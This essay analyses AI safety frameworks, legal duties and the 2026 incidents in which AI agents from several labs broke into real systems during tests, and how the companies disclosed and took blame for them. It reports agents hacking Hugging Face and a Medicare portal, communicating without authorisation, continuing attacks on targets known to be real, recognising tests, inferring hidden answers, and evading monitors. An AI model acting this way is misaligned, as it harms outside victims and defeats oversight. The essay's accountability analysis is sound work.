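- "Until 31 December 2027, we will not release a model if the monitor misses more than 5 of the 200 acts of sabotage in our standard test. The chief safety officer will run the test within 30 days of release, decide whether the model has passed and publish the result."

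In March the monitor misses 14 of the 200 acts, and in April the company releases the model anyway.

| Reviewer's question | Vague promise | Precise promise |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company break it? | Impossible to say | Yes, because 14 is more than 5 |
| When? | No date to check | On the day of release |
| Who should explain? | "We" | The chief safety officer, or whoever overruled them |

Under the vague promise, the company can say it considered the result and judged that its ability to monitor the model had not fallen too far. The reviewer may think this was a bad judgement, but cannot call it a breach.

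OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the tests and safeguards for a model released on 3 September, contains a vague promise about monitoring. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It promised not to accept further decline in how well its models could be monitored "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations. It did not state the limit, though it planned to share more about its approach in the coming months.

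A vague promise gives much more protection when the person who made it also has the final say on what it means. The standard applied to Carlos Abarca at TSB, "reasonable steps", was vague too. It did not protect him, because a regulator decided whether he had taken them.

### Three companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI does not say how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the project AI Lab Watch, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much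 of a commitment".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made at least one of its thresholds less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the first cyber threshold if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. In September 2025 the company changed the test to whether the model gave enough help with such attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The new wording is closer to what people worry about, since cheaper attacks matter only if they do more damage, but it would be harder to prove that a model had reached the threshold.

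Anthropic made the largest change when it removed a safety pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the pledge as a public commitment, dating from 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". "Acceptable" was vague, but the pledge clearly required Anthropic to hold back a model if its measures fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it had not seemed sensible to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

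Some readers objected that the old policy had never been conditional on competitors' behaviour. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the change "massive" and said Anthropic could have stated such a condition from the start. Kaplan's reason may well be sincere, because a company that stops alone does not stop its rivals. But the change also means a reviewer can no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking the old promise.

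Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports that explain why it is continuing to develop and deploy its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says these reports allow Anthropic to signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high even as it decides to proceed. If the decision rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. According to Anthropic, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic has promised fuller explanations but dropped a consequence it used to impose on itself.

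| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Attacks on "many hardened" critical systems | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Enough help with cyberattacks to add severe harm |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk is part of the case | Internal governance bodies |
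| Competitors' conduct | May lower its safeguards on stated conditions | No longer promises to pause alone | Adoption may depend on what others do (February 2025 version) |
| Power to amend | The company | The company, which publishes a log of changes | The company |

OpenAI's exception for competitors is the most detailed. The company can lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The public admission would give a reviewer a date and a decision to examine.

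All three companies can amend their own frameworks. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible in a fast-changing field, but a company is only loosely bound by a promise it can rewrite shortly before a difficult decision.

### When the law enforces a company's promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. On its face, the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that promises to miss no more than 5 acts of sabotage can be fined for missing 14, while one that promises to monitor its models "appropriately" probably cannot.

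Unclear wording in a safety framework can leave room for dispute over whether a company kept its commitments, as happened with OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The framework's table of thresholds lists those safeguards as a requirement for large-scale internal use of such a model, but the neighbouring column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone for long periods. OpenAI denied the allegation. Fortune reported that the company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and this autonomy.

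The incentive may be weaker than it looks. SB 53 applies these duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity and legal costs probably matter more than the fine. The law also requires developers to describe how they define their thresholds, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a standard for how precise a threshold must be.

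The timing does not show that the law made frameworks vaguer. OpenAI adopted the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed. Anthropic dropped its pledge eight weeks after the law took effect, but blamed competition. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to state a threshold, a date for testing and the person who decides, so that a company could not escape liability by leaving them out.

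### The case against precise thresholds

Developers can reply that an exact threshold may give false precision. The tests are new, and scientists do not know at what score a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that setting a threshold was "difficult" for one of its biological tests, which asks a model to predict how small changes to a human protein affect what the protein does. It chose 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40, below that threshold.

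Tests can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target. The test was supposed to hide the fact that there was only one, but some versions of the model inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model had memorised old flaws.

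Even a good test can give the wrong result by chance. In the hypothetical sabotage test, a monitor that misses 2 per cent of all such acts would fail about 21 per cent of the time, by missing more than 5 out of 200. One that misses 4 per cent would pass about 19 per cent of the time. A company could reasonably want to check other evidence before relying on a result close to the pass mark.

Uncertainty about which scores are dangerous is a good argument for treating a threshold as provisional and for letting somebody overrule it with published reasons. It does not justify leaving out who will judge the score or by when, because a developer can specify both without knowing which scores are dangerous.

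### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI faced this kind of judgement in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

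The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

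OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, though it could have cited Irregular's result and the lack of any definition of "many" to keep Astra below the threshold. Vague wording gives a company discretion, which it can also use to be cautious.

### The clause about halting development

For models at the Critical level, the framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Journalists described this duty in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to pausing development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required it to slow down until the right safeguards were in place.

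In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said it had stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

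A reviewer would struggle to decide whether this satisfied the clause. "Further development" could mean all work on Astra or only training that made it more capable. The duty to halt might have begun on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, or on 1 September, when it confirmed that level. If it began on 1 September, a halt of less than a day would have been enough, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The new requirements may have been the standards the clause called for, but the clause does not oblige OpenAI to publish them.

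OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI assessed Astra against the thresholds it had published in April 2025.

### Who could have stopped the release

Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

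| Body | What it knew | What it could decide | What it disclaimed, or what is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | An internal report on the safeguards | A recommendation | Only a summary of the report is public |
| OpenAI's leadership | The same report and the recommendation | Whether to release | Warned that monitoring could miss harmful actions |
| Board's safety committee | Not stated in OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September | Oversight, with the board able to reverse a decision | Not stated there |
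| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests | Nothing about the release under the framework | Made no claim about whether Astra could be monitored overall |
| Apollo Research | Three days of tests | Nothing about the release under the framework | Said low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence |
| Irregular | Its own cyberattack tests | Nothing about the release under the framework | Reported no success against fully hardened targets |

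The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The institute warned that Astra often considered whether the exercise was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. The institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it would succeed.

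Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41 and 51 per cent of samples at its two highest reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

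Disclaimers protect evaluators from blame, but these were also specific enough to show a later inquiry what nobody had established before the release. They also make it harder for OpenAI to use its evaluators as ministers used scientists in 2020, since OpenAI published Apollo's results and caveat together.

Governments had even less formal power over the release. The British institute could report its findings but had no veto under the framework. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to act after a breach, but it does not require anyone's approval before a release. OpenAI's post of 1 September and its *Safety overview* of 3 September do not mention any American government tester, though OpenAI may have consulted one.

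It is fairly clear that OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI wrote that the internal report had informed "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient, but did not say in that passage whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the determination himself. A bank's responsibility map would have named the person responsible in advance.

The standard the leadership applied is much less clear. The framework requires OpenAI to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not give the minimum. Other safeguards were supposed to catch some of what the model let through, so 91.5 per cent may have been ample, but readers cannot tell whether,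 or by how much, the result exceeded OpenAI's minimum.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

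OpenAI already had internal controls and a board committee when it released Astra, so the accord's main addition would have been the auditor. As with the auditors under California's SB 813, its usefulness would depend largely on what it checked. An auditor with access to the full safeguards report could establish whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the evidence, whether OpenAI had set its minimum levels before or after seeing the results, and who approved the release. But if the standard were still "sufficiently minimize", the auditor could confirm that OpenAI's leaders had judged it met but could not say that they were wrong. The accord creates no legal penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

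Two of the companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this and committed Anthropic to it in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model for months, which would address Apollo's complaint about time. The evaluator could also see documents that a company will not publish.

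Access alone would not give an embedded evaluator any power over a release. Suppose the evaluator warns in writing that a safeguard has failed, and the company releases the model two days later. If the evaluator can publish the warning without permission, the company's leaders will have to explain why they went ahead. If the company controls publication, it can keep the warning private and still tell the public that independent evaluators had access throughout.

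## Who answered for the AI agent breaches of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from four companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. No employee chose the targets, and the companies largely decided for themselves when to report a breach and how much of the fault to accept.

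In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In June, another OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Starting in April, three of Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In May, a Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside company's service, and Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies.

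The Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches all happened in tests involving Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. On 4 August OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests.

### When each company found out and whom it told

| Breach | Event | Company found out | Victim told | Public told | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Had already found it | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Two-week training pause, outside investigation |
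| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September by the prime minister | Parliamentary hearing, plans for new laws |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July by Anthropic | Halt to hacking tests, plans for an outside review |
| Meta | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date not given | 5 August by Meta | Promise of a "full retrospective" |
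| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date not given | 18 September, after press inquiries | None mentioned in its statement |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off three days after Hugging Face had told the public. Within a day, OpenAI linked the two events and identified itself as the source of the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for that, since Hugging Face might have taken much longer to trace the attack.

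Anthropic searched its records because of what OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic told them three days after identifying the breaches and told the public three days after that, but the earliest evidence had been in its records since April.

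Google took the longest to go public. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular had told the developers in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need to announce the breaches publicly because its model had done them no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Google confirmed the breaches only when the Wall Street Journal was about to report them or had just done so.

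### The Medicare interval

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the breach in the early hours of 19 June and OpenAI's email to the government at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, both in Australian time. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days, but that mixes the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company took at most 54 days to learn of it and then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government.

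The first part has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs. The second is harder to excuse, because Anthropic took three days to contact organisations that had no idea anything was wrong. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, though Hugging Face was already investigating and the story was public.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to the people affected. Nothing in the published record contradicts him. OpenAI also voluntarily told an agency that had not detected the breach, which suggests it was not trying to hide it. But its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

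The Australian government then had delays of its own. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, took another five to tell the public. In the meantime officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The security chief of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". On 19 September an adviser in the responsible minister's office suggested briefing the country's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

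That text message is a small example of anticipatory blame avoidance, though briefing the institute was also the right thing to do. Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward was fair, but his government was responsible for the last 14 of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement.

### What the companies admitted

None of the four companies denied that a breach had happened, but only some accepted responsibility. Hood and colleagues counted any explanation of what went wrong as an admission of responsibility, although a company concedes little by explaining a breach when the other side already has the evidence. Here, a company counts as accepting responsibility only if it said that something it did or failed to do contributed to the breach or made it worse.

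| Statement | Cause or fault it named | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | Its models, under test with fewer safeguards | Admission without responsibility |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 26 August | Its models, missed warnings and gaps in monitoring | Admission with responsibility |
| OpenAI on Medicare, September | Unintended actions by its models | Admission without responsibility |
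| OpenAI on Medicare, 6 October | Its own handling of the breach | Admission with responsibility |
| Anthropic, 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and checks that both had missed | Admission with shared responsibility |
| Anthropic, 31 August | A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment | Admission without responsibility |
| Meta, August | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Admission without responsibility |
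| Google, September | A model that believed real sites were part of the test | Admission without responsibility |

OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face breach is a borderline case. OpenAI (2026) promised stronger protections, which implies that the old ones were too weak. But the company presented the breach as evidence of how capable AI had become, used a headline about the two companies working together, and did not apologise. Five weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in the company's response to early warnings had contributed.

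OpenAI made the same move over Medicare in less than two weeks. In the company's first comment, a spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company apologised to Australians in a blog post the following week, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that it would also set up a local task force. Both sequences fit the part of the staged-retreat hypothesis that held in the exam failures, in which accepting fault comes last.

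In July, Anthropic listed several precautions that it or Irregular could have taken. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), summarised the cause as "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment", without mentioning Anthropic's own part in that sentence. The post was mainly about changes Anthropic had made since July, so this may just be a careless summary. But people who read only the later post would blame the third party.

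### The testing firm in the middle

"Misconfiguration" explains how the models reached the internet, but not who should have checked that they couldn't. Anthropic had told its models in writing that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment gave them access. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known. Meta blamed only Irregular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular and reports that Meta learned of the breach only when Irregular told it. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) dates Meta's admission to Wednesday 5 August.

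The regulator that fined Carlos Abarca at TSB would not have accepted that answer. The AI companies had supplied models that they knew might be good at hacking, with the usual safeguards switched off. Each had a reason to ask Irregular for proof that the environment was sealed, and Anthropic at least conceded that it should have looked harder. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By saying "as if", Anthropic made a promise about future work without accepting sole responsibility, which would have been inaccurate.

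Irregular first replied that this had not been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). (A sandbox is a sealed environment for running a model.) In a longer account in August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company said its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise and checked that nobody was using it, but had missed a little-known website with the same name. Internet access was on by mistake, and in a handful of runs the models attacked the real site. Irregular blamed "human oversight", said the affected parties had been notified, and promised clearer agreements with customers about how each test was set up.

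Irregular also said that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents, each in a different scenario. The invented company name explains only the first. In the second, a Claude model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and in the third, a model searched for other targets after failing to reach its assigned one. Irregular may have meant that the open internet connection was the common cause, but its wording makes the problem sound smaller than that.

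Irregular never gave a total for such incidents, saying only that they had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It did not say how many simulations it had run. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record there was "a lot of marketing spin in there".

Irregular said it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented. Google did not comment publicly until about a month later, so readers in August could not have known that Gemini was involved. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and a firm that tests models for a living has good reason not to expose a customer. But Irregular was the only organisation that knew about all four developers, and it in effect let each of them choose when to come forward.

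Constantin argues that the breaches' shared cause matters because four companies losing control of four models would be much more alarming than one supplier's mistake. That is right about the Irregular cases, but not about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened in a test OpenAI ran itself. Antena 3 nevertheless listed Hugging Face among the breaches connected with Irregular, so the testing firm was blamed for an attack it had no part in.

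### Blaming the model

A company can also blame the model. Google came close to this when it said, as reassurance, that the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and stopped once it identified them as real. Anthropic said the same of its newest model, but its oldest one, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the target as real in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a training failure. The Opus runs are evidence against separating the two too firmly, and Anthropic was responsible either way, because it had both trained the model and approved the test.

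OpenAI wrote in August that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Like Boris Johnson's remark about a mutant algorithm, this is true of the last step but misleading about the earlier ones, as the rest of OpenAI's account shows. Its staff had chosen a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved, and most of the agents' discussions were about those 198. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

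Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand the significance of the messages, according to OpenAI, and the tests resumed.

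This is the problem of many hands, because one team made the observation and another had the authority to stop the tests. There is no sign that anyone arranged it that way. OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can halt a run or approve restarting it. Its account does not name the people who held those powers in July.

### "Not good enough"

On 6 October Kwon appeared in Sydney before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he began with an apology, telling the committee, "We should have handled our responsibilities better. We are sorry." He also called the company's response "not good enough".

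On its own, "not good enough" is not an apology, since it leaves open what was wrong and who fell short. With the rest of his evidence, Kwon supplied nearly all the parts of one:

- He named the act. OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", he said in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.
- He accepted responsibility for the company, without the "if" that Stephen Byers had used.
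- He expressed regret.
- He promised to notify victims immediately in future, even with partial information, and to search the records of agents' tests back to November 2025.

The promises would do more to prevent a repeat than to repair what had happened. They included no money for the Australian agencies that had spent weeks checking their systems, although OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its wider review. It also said it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

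He was more guarded about the breach than about the delay. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the breach "should not have happened", but also called it accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. The advice was probably sensible, since the Medicare portal was an old system that the government already wanted to replace. But it shifted a little of the responsibility to the victim, because it came from the company whose agent had broken in.

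Kwon also did not say who had decided to wait. When committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. He had already spoken to Albanese and acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. But unlike Jo Moore, Kwon did take questions from a dozen politicians in public.

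### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, carried out the most detailed outside investigation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

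METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, because there was too much material for three people to read. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* noted that METR had used a model from the same family as the attackers. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

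METR disclosed all this itself, along with the other terms. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in had affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and editing, though it stood by its findings.

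Despite these reasons for caution, the investigators showed some independence. When they complained that the first set of records was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The narrow scope of METR's investigation matters more than the free credits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six about the agents and one, added at OpenAI's request, about the test. None covered who at OpenAI had known about the warnings or who had allowed the tests to resume. The agreement also did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether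 the proposed remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did but almost no evidence of how OpenAI managed them. The only support for the claim that the responsible leaders had not understood the earlier warnings is OpenAI's own statement.

### What officials could compel

METR could ask for documents but had no power to demand them. An Australian parliamentary committee can normally summon witnesses and order them to produce papers, but such an order has little force against a chief executive in San Francisco. Kwon appeared before the committee because OpenAI chose to send him.

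Parliament had more success with its own government. On 23 November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They showed the government's nine-day lag, but their only evidence of what happened inside OpenAI was the messages the company had sent.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's rapid review, including a regulator that could test models and impose penalties, compulsory reporting of breaches, and possibly a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. None of these measures will apply to the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The federal police had not investigated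 because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Two American investigations had stronger tools. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A senator acting alone can only request information, but a Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony and ask a court to enforce its demands.

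According to Axios, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to the breaches. The agency investigates mostly in private. It may get a much fuller explanation than Kwon gave in Sydney without the public hearing any of it, unless the case ends in a lawsuit or settlement.

### Whether harsher blame would keep companies quiet

Much of what the public knows about these breaches came from the companies responsible. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and Anthropic found its breaches only because OpenAI had described its own. But OpenAI discussed another episode, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI then said that it needed to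 expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard.

Companies that disclose breaches also attract criticism that silent ones avoid. Antena 3 reported that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic led Senator Bernie Sanders to call for a halt to AI development. The public did not know about Google's breaches for most of that summer. Google gave a different reason for its silence, and there is no evidence that it was trying to escape blame, but another company could conclude that silence is safer.

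Suppose a company finds a breach in its records that nobody else has noticed. If it reports the breach, it will receive 5 units of blame. If it says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and it will then receive 20 units for the cover-up. Silence brings 2 units on average, so a company that cares only about blame will keep quiet. Doubling the blame for everything gives it more reason to keep quiet, because reporting then brings 10 units and silence an average of only 4. If only the blame for a cover-up is tripled, from 20 units to 60, silence brings an average of 6 units against 5 for reporting, so the company will report the breach.

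Harsher blame for a breach could therefore make companies disclose less, but harsher blame for disclosing it late could make them disclose more. The Australian case offers some support for the second effect. Most of the anger there was about the delay, and OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. But the company had also introduced real-time monitoring by then, so it probably found that breach sooner as well.

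Australia's plans follow similar reasoning and would give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Until the law changes, companies can choose whether to disclose, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out, and the government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting. The law can protect companies from a regulator's fines and still let victims claim damages, and it should, because otherwise reporting would become another way to avoid accountability.

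When Albanese announced the plans, he did not say how quickly companies would have to report. A limit of three days from discovery would have required OpenAI to tell the government about Medicare by 15 August at the latest. But it would not have limited the weeks OpenAI took to find the breach, or the three months Anthropic had evidence of its first incident in its records without examining it, and a company that never checked what its agents had done would not miss the deadline at all.
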